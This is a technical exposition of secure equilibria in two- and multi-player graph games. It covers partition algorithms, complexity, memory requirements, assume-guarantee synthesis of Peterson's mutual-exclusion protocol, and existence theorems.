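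Each vertex in W11 has a pair of retaliating strategies that make both players win. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither payoff can rise. The equilibrium is secure because a player who deviates in a way that makes the other lose also loses. No secure equilibrium from such a vertex can have payoffs (1,0). Player 2 would already be losing and could deviate without lowering their own payoff, so security would require player 1 to win whatever player 2 does. The Nash condition would require player 2 to lose whatever player 2 does. Player 1's strategy would then be strongly winning, and the vertex would be in W10 instead. The same argument rules out (0,1). The only other possible secure payoff is (0,0), which both players rank below (1,1).

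Suppose that, from a vertex in W00, player 1 could not stop player 2 from winning. By determinacy, player 2 would then have a strategy that guarantees φ2, and this strategy would be retaliating. Against one of player 1's retaliating strategies, player 2 would win and player 1 would therefore win too, which cannot happen in W00. So player 1 has a strategy that makes player 2 lose whatever happens, and likewise player 2 has one that makes player 1 lose. When they play these strategies, the payoffs are (0,0), and neither player can raise their own payoff or lower the other's by deviating.

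This completes the proof that every vertex has a single best secure payoff profile. The argument works only for two players, and uniqueness fails with three.

### Computing the four sets

The partition leads to an algorithm:

1. Solve the zero-sum game in which player 1 tries to achieve φ1 ∧ ¬φ2. The vertices from which player 1 wins form W10.
2. Solve the zero-sum game in which player 2 tries to achieve φ2 ∧ ¬φ1. The vertices from which player 2 wins form W01.
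3. Delete both sets from the graph. In what remains, find the vertices from which some infinite path satisfies φ1 ∧ φ2. They form W11.
4. The vertices left over form W00.

The third step needs only a path search because the players cooperate in it. In the Büchi game, the first two steps find nothing, because player 2 can always stop player 1 from winning by moving from s0 to s3, and player 1 can likewise stop player 2 by moving from s2 to s3. So nothing is deleted, and the cooperative cycle satisfies both objectives from each vertex on it. This gives W11 = {s0, s1, s2, s4} and W00 = {s3}.

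The founding game shows why the deletion matters. At s1, the relay can drop the message and win while the sender loses, so s1 is in W01, as is s3, where dropped messages end up. The path from s0 through s1 to s4 would satisfy both objectives, but s1 has been deleted. The only move left from s0 is to s2, where both players lose, so the algorithm puts s0 in W00, which agrees with the earlier analysis.

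To see why the search is correct, take Büchi or parity objectives, which depend only on what happens infinitely often. Suppose the players agree to follow a path that avoids W10 and W01 and satisfies both objectives. If player 2 leaves the path at some vertex, player 1 switches to a retaliating strategy from there. Such a strategy exists because the vertex is not in W01, and it prevents player 2 from winning unless player 1 wins too. The same threat deters player 1 from leaving the path. Conversely, no path that enters W10 can be the outcome of two retaliating strategies that both win, because player 1 could switch to a strongly winning strategy there and make player 2 lose.

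Chatterjee and colleagues state the third step for all Borel objectives, which is too general. Suppose four vertices a, b, c and d lie in a row, with one edge from each to the next and an edge from d to itself. Player 1 has to reach d and player 2 has to reach b. Only one play starts at a, and both players win it. From c or d, player 1 wins but player 2 can no longer reach b, so both vertices belong to W10. Deleting them cuts the path, and the algorithm wrongly puts a in W00. The problem disappears if each vertex also records which targets the token has already visited. This error does not affect the partition theorem.

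### What the result adds to a worst-case proof

In the Büchi game, a worst-case proof fails for both players at every vertex. Player 2 can always prevent player 1 from winning by moving to s3, and player 1 can do the same to player 2.

Chatterjee and colleagues replace the two worst-case proofs with two weaker ones. The first shows that the starting vertex is in W10 or W11, and the second shows that it is in W01 or W11. Together they show that it is in W11, so there is a pair of strategies that satisfies both specifications and that neither player can exploit.

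The guarantee of joint success applies only to that pair. Two retaliating strategies from different pairs may not work together. For example, if both programs shut the machine down at the first opportunity, both strategies are retaliating, but both programs fail. If the other program changes, only the assume-guarantee statement still holds: player 1 wins if player 2 does. On its own, this does not show that either program succeeds.

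### How hard the computation is

The complexity of computing the four sets depends on how the designer writes the objectives. For temporal-logic formulas, Chatterjee and colleagues show that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like classical synthesis, the special case in which φ2 is ¬φ1. For fixed formulas, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the graph.

For parity objectives, their algorithm takes time (nd)^(2d), where n is the size of the graph and d is the largest number of priorities (the numbers on the vertices) in either objective. This is not a serious obstacle when d is small. In the Büchi game, the first step is a parity game with only three priorities. Player 1 needs the play to visit s0 infinitely often and s4 only finitely often, so s4 gets the number 1, s0 gets 2 and every other vertex gets 3. The smallest number that appears infinitely often is then even exactly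 when player 1 succeeds. Mizuno and colleagues show that deciding whether a secure equilibrium with a required payoff profile exists is P-hard even when both players have Büchi objectives, which means it is at least as hard as any problem with a polynomial-time algorithm.

The problem is harder if d can grow. Chatterjee and colleagues place all four sets in co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. This is right for W10 and W01. A strong win is a conjunction of two parity objectives, φ1 and ¬φ2. *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* (2013) restates the known result that deciding whether a player can guarantee such a conjunction is co-NP-hard. Mizuno and colleagues derive from this that deciding whether a secure equilibrium with payoffs (1,0) exists is co-NP-hard.

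The co-NP bound does not seem right for W11. A retaliating strategy has to guarantee a disjunction, ¬φ1 ∨ φ2. Deciding whether a player can guarantee a disjunction of two parity objectives is NP-hard, and yes answers have short proofs. This problem reduces to W11 if we let player 1 choose at the start between a vertex where both players win and a game in which player 2 needs the disjunction. The starting vertex is then in W11 exactly when player 2 can retaliate inside that game. So deciding membership in W11 is also NP-hard, and it can be in co-NP only if NP and co-NP are equal.

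### What has changed for parity games

Computer scientists have made great progress on games with a single parity objective since 2004. In 2017, Calude and colleagues published the first quasipolynomial algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows only logarithmically (Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues, 2022). No polynomial algorithm was known when the 2022 paper was written.

It is now available through *mean-payoff games*, in which every edge carries a number and one player tries to maximize the long-run average while the other tries to minimize it. A parity game with n vertices and highest priority d becomes a mean-payoff game when every edge leaving a vertex of priority p gets the number n^(d−p), with a minus sign if p is odd. A cycle without repeated vertices has at most n edges, so its smallest priority outweighs all the others together, and the average over the cycle is positive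 exactly when that priority is even.

The numbers in this translation are enormous, and older algorithms for mean-payoff games took longer as the numbers grew. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of steps does not depend on them. It also handles games in which chance decides the move at some vertices, and it is polynomial for any fixed number of such vertices, which covers parity games because they have none. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a quasipolynomial algorithm for stochastic games. It also describes the chain of reductions from parity games through mean-payoff games to stochastic games, so an efficient algorithm for stochastic games also solves the other two. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial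 algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

For secure equilibria, this helps whenever at least one of the two objectives is simpler than parity. Suppose player 1 has a parity objective and player 2 has a *co-Büchi* objective, which is to stay inside a given set from some point on. To win strongly, player 1 has to satisfy the parity objective and also leave that set infinitely often. This becomes an ordinary parity game if each vertex also records the smallest priority seen since the token was last outside the set. That priority counts only when the token leaves the set again, and every other step gets a large odd priority. The graph grows by a factor of about d. Similar constructions cover Büchi, reachability and safety objectives, so computing the whole partition now takes polynomial time in all these cases.

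The difficulty remains with two parity objectives, because a polynomial algorithm for their conjunction would prove that P equals NP, so researchers have improved the exponential algorithms instead. A conjunction of parity objectives is a *Streett* objective, a list of k conditions of the form "if the token visits this set infinitely often, it also visits that one infinitely often". *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) speeds up the computation of winning strategies, which previously meant solving a parity game on a graph k! times as large, but the new running time still contains a factor k!. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) takes some polynomial algorithms that find only part of the answer and extends them to conjunctions.

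### Which strategies need memory

A *memoryless* strategy chooses its move from the current vertex alone. In a zero-sum game with a parity objective, a player who can win can always do so with a memoryless strategy. In the Büchi game, however, no memoryless strategy of either player both retaliates and allows both to win. If player 2 always moves from s0 to s2, player 1 can take the shortcut forever, and if player 2 always moves to s3, nobody wins. If player 1 always moves from s2 to s4, player 2 can skip s0 forever, and if player 1 always moves to s0 or s3, player 2 never wins. Each player needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the other has had their turn.

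Chatterjee and colleagues determine for every combination of objectives whether player 1 may need memory:

| Player 1's objective | A strong win may need memory if player 2's objective is | A retaliating strategy that lets both win may need memory if player 2's objective is |
|---|---|---|
| safety | never | never |
| reachability | safety, Büchi, co-Büchi or parity | safety, Büchi, co-Büchi or parity |
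| Büchi | safety, co-Büchi or parity | safety, Büchi, co-Büchi or parity |
| co-Büchi | safety | safety, Büchi, co-Büchi or parity |
| parity | safety, co-Büchi or parity | safety, Büchi, co-Büchi or parity |

Player 1 may need memory for a strong win. Suppose player 1 owns a vertex with two neighbours, each of which leads straight back. Player 1 has to visit the left neighbour infinitely often, and player 2 wins if the token eventually stops visiting the right one. For a strong win, player 1 must keep visiting both neighbours forever, for example by alternating. A memoryless strategy can't do this because it always chooses the same neighbour.

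Retaliation needs memory because player 1 has to give player 2 a chance before punishing them. The token-passing game used earlier to compare friendly and hostile preferences shows this if player 2 now has to avoid, rather than reach, the vertex where player 1 can end the play. If player 1 always passes, player 2 can pass back forever and win alone. If player 1 ends the play at once, both lose. Player 1 should pass once, so that player 2 can end the play at player 1's target. If player 2 passes the token back instead, player 1 should end the play.

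Retaliation needs no memory if player 2 has a reachability objective. In W11, player 2 cannot reach the target before the token enters the region where player 1 can guarantee their own objective. Otherwise player 2 would have won already and could then make player 1 lose, so the vertex would be in W01. Player 1 only has to move towards that region and then play a memoryless winning strategy. Neither player needs memory in W00 when both have parity objectives, because each only has to prevent the other from winning, which is also a parity objective.

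*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) identifies a class of games in which secure equilibria never need memory. In a *priority game*, each vertex has one priority for both players, and the recurring priority that decides the play determines both payoffs. Replacing every outcome with a win for one player or the other gives a parity game, which has memoryless winning strategies. The paper builds a secure equilibrium from memoryless strategies too. Computing this equilibrium took quasipolynomial time in 2017 and takes polynomial time with the new algorithms for parity games.

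The Büchi game is not a priority game. The cycle through s0 and s2 gives (1,0), and the cycle through s2, s4 and s1 gives (0,1). In a priority game, which has a single priority numbering, a play that goes round both cycles infinitely often would have the same payoffs as one of them, because one priority decides the result. In the Büchi game, such a play gives (1,1).

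## Two processes that share a resource: secure equilibria in program synthesis

Chatterjee and colleagues propose verifying real components with the two weaker proofs from the Büchi game, one for W10 ∪ W11 and one for W01 ∪ W11.

Each proof resembles a plain assume-guarantee statement, but such statements also hold in W00, where both components fail. So an engineer who proves only that each component succeeds if the other does still has to show separately that the two can succeed together.

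The weaker proofs can still be easy to check. Proving each component separately takes less work because the other component can be simplified, so a proof about the sender need not track every variable of the relay. Chatterjee and Henzinger retain this advantage for Büchi objectives by using three simplified graphs. The first merges vertices so that component 1 keeps a move only if all the merged vertices allow it, while the other players gain every move that any merged vertex allows. If component 1 can retaliate in this graph, it can retaliate in the original. The second graph does the same for component 2. The third restricts both components and is used to show that they can succeed together without leaving the region covered by the first two proofs.

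Their rule for safety objectives seems to fail because it omits the third graph. Suppose component 1 has to move to a vertex of component 2, and the only edge from that vertex leads to a crash that violates both specifications. Simplifying component 2 can add an edge that avoids the crash, and simplifying component 1 can add an edge that bypasses component 2's vertex. The components can then succeed together in each simplified graph, but not in the original.

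Besides agreeing on one pair of strategies, as in the Büchi game, the components must each see enough of the other's behaviour to retaliate.

### Two unfinished programs

In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, Chatterjee and Henzinger use secure equilibria to construct programs as well as to verify them. Their example is mutual exclusion. Two processes share a resource, such as a printer, and the part of each program that uses the resource is its *critical section*. Process 1 repeats these steps:

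1. Set flag 1 to true, which requests entry, and set a shared variable called *turn* to 2.
2. Wait as long as some condition, the *guard*, holds.
3. Enter the critical section, stay for a finite time and leave.
4. Set flag 1 to false.
5. Do other work for any length of time, possibly forever, and go back to step 1.

Process 2 runs the same program with the numbers 1 and 2 exchanged, so it sets *turn* to 1. The programmer has not chosen the guards. A guard can depend on the two flags and on *turn*, which together have eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible guards. Chatterjee and Henzinger leave eight in the code as options and discard the others as useless.

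A scheduler decides which process takes the next step. It must be *fair*, meaning that it runs each process infinitely often, but it can otherwise choose any order. A correct program must work with every fair scheduler.

Process 1's specification, Φ1, requires that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time, and that whenever flag 1 is true, process 1 eventually enters its critical section. Φ2 has the same first requirement, and also requires that whenever flag 2 is true, process 2 eventually enters its critical section.

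### Three versions of the synthesis problem

*Co-synthesis* means constructing several components at once from their specifications. Let P1 and P2 be the unfinished programs, and P1′ and P2′ finished versions of them. A finished version may use extra variables, but it can only make moves that the unfinished program allows. Write R for the scheduler, ∥ for running side by side, and ⊨ for "satisfies in every possible run". Each version of the problem asks whether there are a P1′ and a P2′ such that the following holds for every fair R:

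- Cooperative: P1′ ∥ P2′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ1 ∧ Φ2.
- Competitive: P1′ ∥ P2 ∥ R ⊨ Φ1, and P1 ∥ P2′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ2.
- Assume-guarantee: P1′ ∥ P2 ∥ R ⊨ Φ2 → Φ1, and P1 ∥ P2′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ1 → Φ2, and P1′ ∥ P2′ ∥ R ⊨ Φ1 ∧ Φ2.

In the last two versions, each finished program runs against the other process's unfinished one, which may choose any of its options at any time but can do nothing else. Process 2, for example, can't change flag 1.

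The first two assume-guarantee conditions state that both programs retaliate, and the third that they succeed together. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives an example of what can happen without the third. A system has to grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that the environment doesn't repeat a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies the requirement that the assumptions imply the guarantee, because after the first request the environment breaks the second assumption if it makes another request and the first if it doesn't.

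### What the three versions return

The cooperative version has a solution in which process 1 waits while *turn* is 2, process 2 waits while *turn* is 1, and both always request entry again as soon as they leave. Each process lets the other in by making a new request, so they alternate. If process 2 enters once and then does other work forever, it meets its own specification, but process 1 waits forever for *turn* to change.

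The competitive version has no solution. Once process 1 is in its critical section, the scheduler can run process 2 until it requests entry, chooses a guard that is false at that moment and enters its critical section too. This violates mutual exclusion and therefore Φ1. Process 1 could avoid this by never entering, but then its own request would go unanswered, which also violates Φ1.

If process 2 enters the critical section while process 1 is in it, process 2 violates Φ2 as well as Φ1, so this behaviour does not count against a solution in the assume-guarantee version. The result depends on mutual exclusion being part of both specifications. If only Φ1 required it, process 2 could enter without violating Φ2, and the assume-guarantee version would have no solution either.

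Chatterjee and Henzinger go through the eight guards and find, for every guard but one, a process 2 and a fair scheduler that make process 1 wait forever while process 2 meets its specification. Their schedules in fact settle all 256 guards. Flag 1 is always true when process 1 checks its guard, so only four situations matter:

| Flag 2 | *turn* | Should process 1 wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
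| true | 1 | no | Process 2 can keep requesting and entering, and the scheduler can run process 1 only at moments like this one. |
| false | 2 | no | Process 2 may have left for good, and nothing will change. |
| false | 1 | no | The same. |
| true | 2 | yes | Otherwise process 1 would never wait and could walk in on process 2. |

Process 1 must therefore wait exactly while flag 2 is true and *turn* is 2. By symmetry, process 2 must wait exactly while flag 1 is true and *turn* is 1. This is Gary Peterson's well-known protocol. A figure in the 2007 paper swaps the two values of *turn*, but the paper's case analysis selects the correct guards.

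Suppose both processes have requested entry. The one that set *turn* last finds the other's flag true and *turn* set to the other process, so it waits, which ensures mutual exclusion. Now suppose process 1 is waiting. If process 2 makes a new request, it sets *turn* to 1, and *turn* keeps that value until process 1 has entered. If process 2 makes no new request, either it leaves and its flag stays false, or its flag is true but it never enters. Process 1 waits forever only in the last case, and then process 2 has violated Φ2.

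Assume-guarantee synthesis thus yields Peterson's protocol and no other, as long as the guards use only the flags and *turn*. The unfinished code already contains these variables and the steps that set them, so the method did not produce the protocol from scratch.

### The scheduler as a third player

To solve the problem in general, Chatterjee and Henzinger build a game graph for three players: the two processes and a scheduler. Each vertex records the values of all variables and whose move it is. The scheduler chooses which process runs, that process updates its variables in any way its unfinished code allows, and the scheduler moves again. The processes' objectives are Φ1 and Φ2, and the scheduler's objective is to be fair.

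The scheduler can always be fair, whatever the processes do, so its payoff is 1 in every equilibrium. The processes can then compare outcomes by the same lexicographic rule as in a two-player game. The scheduler's own second preference is that as few processes as possible succeed. Chatterjee and Henzinger look for a *winning secure equilibrium*, in which every player succeeds, and compute the vertices where one exists as follows:

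1. Find U1, the vertices from which process 1 can satisfy Φ1 against process 2 and every fair scheduler. Find U2 for process 2 in the same way.
2. Within U1, find Z1, the vertices from which process 1 and a fair scheduler can together satisfy Φ1 and violate Φ2. Find Z2 within U2 in the same way.
3. Delete Z1 and Z2. In what remains, find the vertices from which the two processes can together satisfy both specifications against every fair scheduler.

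In the two-player algorithm the last step was a path search. Here it is another game, because the scheduler opposes the two processes.

According to their theorem, assume-guarantee synthesis has a solution exactly when the starting vertex remains after this computation. This does not seem to hold in general. Suppose process 1 can either finish safely, which satisfies both specifications, or start a race, in which the next process to run satisfies its own specification and violates the other's. There is a winning secure equilibrium in which process 1 finishes safely, because the scheduler would run process 2 first in any race. But assume-guarantee synthesis has no solution, since the unfinished process 1 may start a race, a fair scheduler may run it again at once, and no version of process 2 can prevent this. The equilibrium only has to withstand one deviation at a time, while the synthesis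 conditions must hold for every combination of the other process and the scheduler.

Computing Z1 and Z2 in the whole graph instead of within U1 and U2 repairs the algorithm for objectives that depend only on what happens infinitely often, such as Büchi and parity. The flaw does not affect the analysis of Peterson's protocol, because that analysis checks the synthesis conditions directly.

For a graph of a given size, the computation needed is similar to that for the two-player problem, but the graph can be enormous because each additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of vertices.

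### Variables that the other process cannot read

All of this assumes that each process can read every variable of the other, but real programs have local variables. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information*, built a tool that also handles local variables. They first ran it on the mutual exclusion example without any restrictions. After 26 seconds it returned guards that depended on seemingly arbitrary combinations of all the variables, including the other process's current position in its code. Another solution makes process 1 check whether process 2 is busy with its other work, which is information that should be local to process 2.

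In their version of the problem, the programmer lists the variables each missing piece may depend on. If each guard may read only *turn* and the other process's flag, Peterson's protocol is again the only assume-guarantee solution, and the tool finds it in 19 seconds. With the same restrictions, cooperative synthesis takes 7 seconds and returns a faulty pair of guards. Process 1 has Peterson's guard, but process 2 waits whenever *turn* is 1, without checking flag 1. Process 2 therefore starves if a programmer later lets process 1 do other work forever.

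The complexity depends on what the processes can see, whether the designer limits their memory, and the type of specification. Bloem and colleagues consider safety specifications, full temporal logic, and an intermediate class called GR(1), which contains conditions of the form "if these events all keep happening, then those events all keep happening".

| Specifications | Full information, limited memory | Partial information, limited memory | Full information, unlimited memory | Partial information, unlimited memory |
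|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | undecidable |
| GR(1) | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial | undecidable |
| Temporal logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

GR(1) gets easier when the processes have more memory because a strategy with memory can alternate between two vertices that it has to keep visiting. A strategy without memory needs a single loop through both, and finding such a loop is NP-hard even when there is no opponent. The last column follows from earlier results that games with three players who see only part of the state are undecidable, even for safety objectives.

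No algorithm can therefore solve the general problem with local variables. Bloem and colleagues instead fix the amount of extra memory, look for a solution within that limit, and raise the limit if they find no solution. This eventually finds a solution if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever.

For each limit, they translate the specification into an automaton that runs alongside the programs and enters a rejecting state infinitely often if a run violates the specification. A solver then looks for the missing pieces of code and a number for every reachable combination of program state and automaton state. The numbers may never fall from one step to the next and must rise whenever the automaton enters a rejecting state. A loop through a rejecting state would require a number to be larger than itself, so if such numbers exist, no run violates the specification. The tool writes one set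 of constraints for each of the three assume-guarantee conditions and solves them all at once, with the same unknown pieces of code in each. The flaw in the game reduction does not affect the tool, because it works directly from the conditions.

### Experiments

All the test programs are small. The model of Peterson's protocol has seven bits of state, three for each process's position in its code and one for *turn*. Bloem and colleagues ran the tool on an ordinary notebook, and the extra cost of the assume-guarantee conditions was moderate:

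| Problem | Cooperative | Assume-guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson's protocol, restricted guards | 7 s | 19 s |
| Two buffers with 7 cells each | 31 s | 47 s |
| Two buffers with 8 cells each | 636 s | 1,097 s |
| Locking in a device driver | 35 s | 54 s |

In the buffer problem, one process fills a buffer while the other empties a second one, and then they swap. The time jumps when the buffers grow from 7 to 8 cells because the counters need another bit.

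The assume-guarantee conditions save time when someone changes the code later. Bloem and colleagues added a variable to process 2 that had to be true infinitely often and false infinitely often. Starting from the existing solution, the tool needed 55 seconds to complete process 2, or 74 seconds including the original synthesis. Solving the enlarged problem for both processes from scratch took 263 seconds. Process 1 needs no new proof, because it meets its specification whenever process 2 does. But the new process 2 must meet Φ2 while running next to the existing process 1, because a retaliating program may cause the failure of a partner that would have succeeded with another program.

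The tests also include the file-sharing example from rational synthesis, with the added requirement that each process offer uploads infinitely often. One cooperative solution works only as long as neither process uploads and downloads at the same time. If process 2 starts doing both at every step, it still meets its specification, but process 1 goes on uploading and never downloads again. The tool finds a solution without this weakness in under a second.

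Several of the tests show that a synthesis tool can satisfy a specification in ways the designer did not intend. In the buffer problem, Bloem and colleagues first required only that the processes never touch the same cell at the same time, and the tool made both wait forever. In the device driver problem, a simplified version of a real bug in Linux, the tool had to decide which pairs of instructions the scheduler may not separate. The specification had to require each process to let the other run regularly, since otherwise a process could make its whole loop uninterruptible. In both cases the designer has to add requirements about progress, because no equilibrium concept can supply them.

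The tool can also introduce new variables. Bloem and colleagues removed *turn*, allowed one new shared bit m, which starts as false, and asked for as few updates of m as possible. In the tool's first solution, each process waited forever after its first visit, so the synchronisation had to work only once. After they let the environment decide how long the other work lasts, the tool took 74 seconds to find a protocol that doesn't use the flags. Process 1 waits while m is false, and sets m to false at every step of its other work. Process 2 waits while m is true, and sets m to true at every step of its other work. While a process doesn't need the resource, it keeps giving the turn to the other.

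This protocol is simpler than Peterson's but less robust. If process 2 entered once and then worked forever without updating m, it would starve process 1 while still meeting its own specification. Process 1 is therefore protected from starvation only if process 2 updates m as the protocol prescribes, whereas in Peterson's protocol the unfinished code already fixes the updates of *turn* and the flags.

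### More processes, and the need to agree on a pair

The definition extends to more than two processes in at least two ways, which *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) compares. One can require that a process succeeds whenever all the others do, or whenever at least one of them does. The second requirement is stronger, except with two processes, where they are the same. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) uses the first for protocols with three participants.

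Brenguier and colleagues also object that the processes have to agree on one solution. In the protocol with the bit m, exchanging the two programs gives another solution that is just as good. But if the team for process 1 takes its program from one solution and the team for process 2 from the other, both processes run the same code. Either both wait for m to become true, which never happens, or both find m false at the start and enter together. Neither outcome contradicts the assume-guarantee conditions, because both processes fail.

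Brenguier and colleagues propose a rule that lets each team choose its program without such an agreement. Each process must use a strategy that no other strategy dominates and that succeeds against all undominated strategies of the others. Any combination of such strategies satisfies every specification. Deciding whether suitable strategies exist takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives. Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, keep secure equilibrium but replace the pair of strategies with a pair of new specifications. Any two programs that meet these specifications form a winning secure equilibrium.

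## A three-player game and the competing definitions of security

A process that breaks its promise without hurting itself can harm only one other process in a two-process system, but when there is a third, it can harm one and help another. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a small game where this happens, and their two definitions of security for more than two players give different results for it.

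The game can be read as another relay. Player 1, the relay, wins if it forwards a message to at least one of two stations, players 2 and 3. Each station wins if it receives the message. Only the relay moves. Suppose for now that it can forward the message only once, so it chooses between the payoff profiles (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). Both are Nash equilibria, because the relay wins either way and the stations have no choices.

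One definition extends secure profiles directly. It requires that no player can lower another's payoff by changing only their own strategy, unless the change also lowers their own payoff. Neither outcome meets this requirement. If the relay forwards to station 2, it could forward to station 3 instead without lowering its own payoff, and station 2 would lose. If it forwards to station 3, it could likewise switch to station 2, and station 3 would lose.

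The other definition extends the lexicographic preferences. Player i prefers the payoff profile v′ to v if

v_i′ > v_i, or v_i′ = v_i, no other player gets more in v′ than in v, and at least one other player gets less.

If these preferences replace the two-player ones, both outcomes are secure. Moving from (1,1,0) to (1,0,1) hurts station 2 but helps station 3, so the relay does not prefer it.

The 2005 version of the founding paper presents the two definitions as equivalent, by analogy with the two-player case, and then counts both outcomes as secure. Only one direction of the two-player proof holds with three players. If a Nash equilibrium meets the stricter condition, no player has a switch that they prefer. The proof of the converse relied on a player always preferring to hurt the opponent when this does not lower their own payoff. With three players, a switch that hurts one opponent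 may help the other, and then the player does not prefer it.

The example also shows that the best secure outcome need not be unique, because neither (1,1,0) nor (1,0,1) is at least as good as the other for every player. If the relay has to pick one station from each of k pairs, all 2^k selections are secure equilibria under the preference order, and no two are comparable.

In Chatterjee and colleagues' graph, the token returns to the relay after each delivery, so the relay can also serve both stations. The outcome (1,1,1) satisfies all three specifications but is not secure under either definition, because the relay could stop after one delivery, still satisfy its own specification, and make the other station fail.

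### Strongly secure, sum-secure and secure

De Pril, Flesch and colleagues (2014), in *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information*, pointed out that the definitions are not equivalent and gave them separate names. They keep the name *secure equilibrium* for the version with the preference order. A Nash equilibrium that meets the stricter condition is a *strongly secure equilibrium*. (The name differs by two letters from the *strong secure equilibrium* of Brice, a separate concept that concerns harm done by groups of players.)

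Their proofs use a version in between. A *sum-secure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which a player who switches without changing their own payoff cannot lower the sum of the others' payoffs. Every strongly secure equilibrium is sum-secure, because if nobody else's payoff falls, neither does the sum. Every sum-secure equilibrium is secure, because a switch that hurts someone and helps no one would lower the sum. In the following games, player 1 makes a single choice and nobody else moves:

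| Player 1's options | Strongly secure | Sum-secure | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) or (1,0,1) | neither | both | both |
| (1,1,1,0) or (1,0,0,1) | neither | (1,0,0,1) | both |
| (1,1,1) or (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) |

For two players, all three concepts coincide. For three players with win-or-lose payoffs, "secure" and "sum-secure" still coincide, because a switch that reduces the number of winners among two opponents cannot help either of them. They differ in the four-player game in the table, where player 1 can make two players lose by letting another win.

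Adding up payoffs lets one player's gain cancel another's equal loss, which makes sense only if the payoffs are on a common scale. With win-or-lose payoffs, the sum is the number of winners. The scheduler in Chatterjee and Henzinger's synthesis method uses the same count to break ties.

De Pril and colleagues consider it a serious drawback that even very simple games can lack a strongly secure equilibrium. For verification, this is less clearly a fault. The team that builds station 2 wants to know whether it can rely on every correct relay. It can't, because a relay that serves only station 3 is also correct, and the lack of a strongly secure equilibrium correctly indicates this. If the team learned only that (1,1,0) is a secure equilibrium, it might wrongly conclude that the relay's own interest protects station 2. So the strongly secure version is the one that can be read as an enforceable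 contract.

The three definitions agree when every player wins, because no payoff can then rise and so a switch of strategy that hurts one player cannot help another. Nayak and Schmuck start from the preference order for any number of players, but they restate a winning secure equilibrium without it, as one in which all specifications hold and any player who breaks another's specification by switching strategy also breaks their own. Co-synthesis needs only equilibria of this kind, so the mistaken equivalence does not affect it.

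### Two existence theorems

Before 2014, existence results for secure equilibria covered only two-player games, except for one result that allowed a third player who can always win, such as a scheduler that can always be fair. De Pril and colleagues then proved two theorems for any finite number of players, in games where the players take turns and see everything that has happened.

The *finite-range theorem* applies to games without chance in which every payoff function is Borel and takes only finitely many values. The game may have any number of vertices and moves, even infinitely many.

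The *continuity theorem* covers games in which a move can lead to a random vertex, and players then compare expected payoffs. It requires countably many vertices, finitely many moves at each, and payoff functions that are bounded and continuous. A payoff function is continuous if plays that agree for long enough have arbitrarily close payoffs.

Both theorems guarantee a secure equilibrium, and their proofs show that it is also sum-secure. Without the theorems' conditions, even a Nash equilibrium may not exist. De Pril and colleagues give two examples with a single player. In the first, the player names a positive whole number k and earns 1 − 1/k. A larger k always earns more, so there is no best choice. The payoff is continuous, but the player has infinitely many moves. In the second, the player decides each day whether to stop, earning 1 − 1/n for stopping on day n and 0 for never stopping.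 There are only two moves each day, but the payoff is not continuous, because stopping very late earns almost 1 and never stopping earns 0, although the two plays are identical until the stop. Both examples also have infinitely many payoff values.

The finite-range theorem covers every win-or-lose game with Borel objectives, including reachability, safety, Büchi and parity objectives. The continuity theorem covers games of fixed length and games with rewards discounted at a fixed rate, but it does not directly cover win-or-lose reachability, because a play may reach the target arbitrarily late.

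De Pril and colleagues show how to replace some win-or-lose objectives with continuous payoffs. For safety, a player earns 1 − 1/(n+1) if the play first leaves the safe set at step n, and 1 if it never does. For a Büchi objective, the player earns the sum of 1/2^k over every step k at which the play is in the target set. This changes the aim of the Büchi objective considerably, because a play that starts in the target set and never returns earns 1, the same as a play that starts outside and is in the target set at every later step.

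### Proof of the finite-range theorem: putting the second preference into the payoffs

The proof changes the payoffs so that a Nash equilibrium of the new game is a sum-secure equilibrium of the original game. Let n be the number of players, d the smallest difference between two distinct payoff values, R the largest absolute value of any payoff, and δ = d/(2nR).

1. Replace each player's payoff u_i by w_i = u_i − δ · (the sum of the other players' payoffs).
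2. This does not upset player i's own ranking. If u_i rises, it rises by at least d. The sum of the other n − 1 payoffs changes by at most 2R(n − 1), so the subtracted term changes by at most δ · 2R(n − 1) = d(n − 1)/n, which is less than d. So w_i rises too.
3. A Nash equilibrium of the new game is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the old one, since a switch that raised u_i would also raise w_i.
4. It is also sum-secure. Suppose player i's switch leaves u_i unchanged. In the new game the switch cannot raise w_i, so it cannot lower the sum of the others' payoffs.
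5. The new game has a Nash equilibrium, which the players construct with threats.

Suppose all the other players join forces to keep w_i as low as possible. For each of the finitely many values r that w_i can take, Martin's determinacy theorem implies that either player i can guarantee at least r or the others can keep w_i below r. The largest r that player i can guarantee is the *value* of the position for player i. Every player follows a strategy that guarantees their own value after every history. If player i deviates from the resulting play, the others carry out their threat. They stop pursuing their own payoffs and hold player i to the value of the position that the deviation leads to.

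No player gains by deviating from the agreed play. On that play, player i gets at least the value of every position along it, because player i's own strategy guarantees this. A move by player i cannot lead to a position with a higher value for player i, since the value of the current position already counts the best move available. So if player i deviates, the other players hold player i to a payoff no higher than that of the agreed play.

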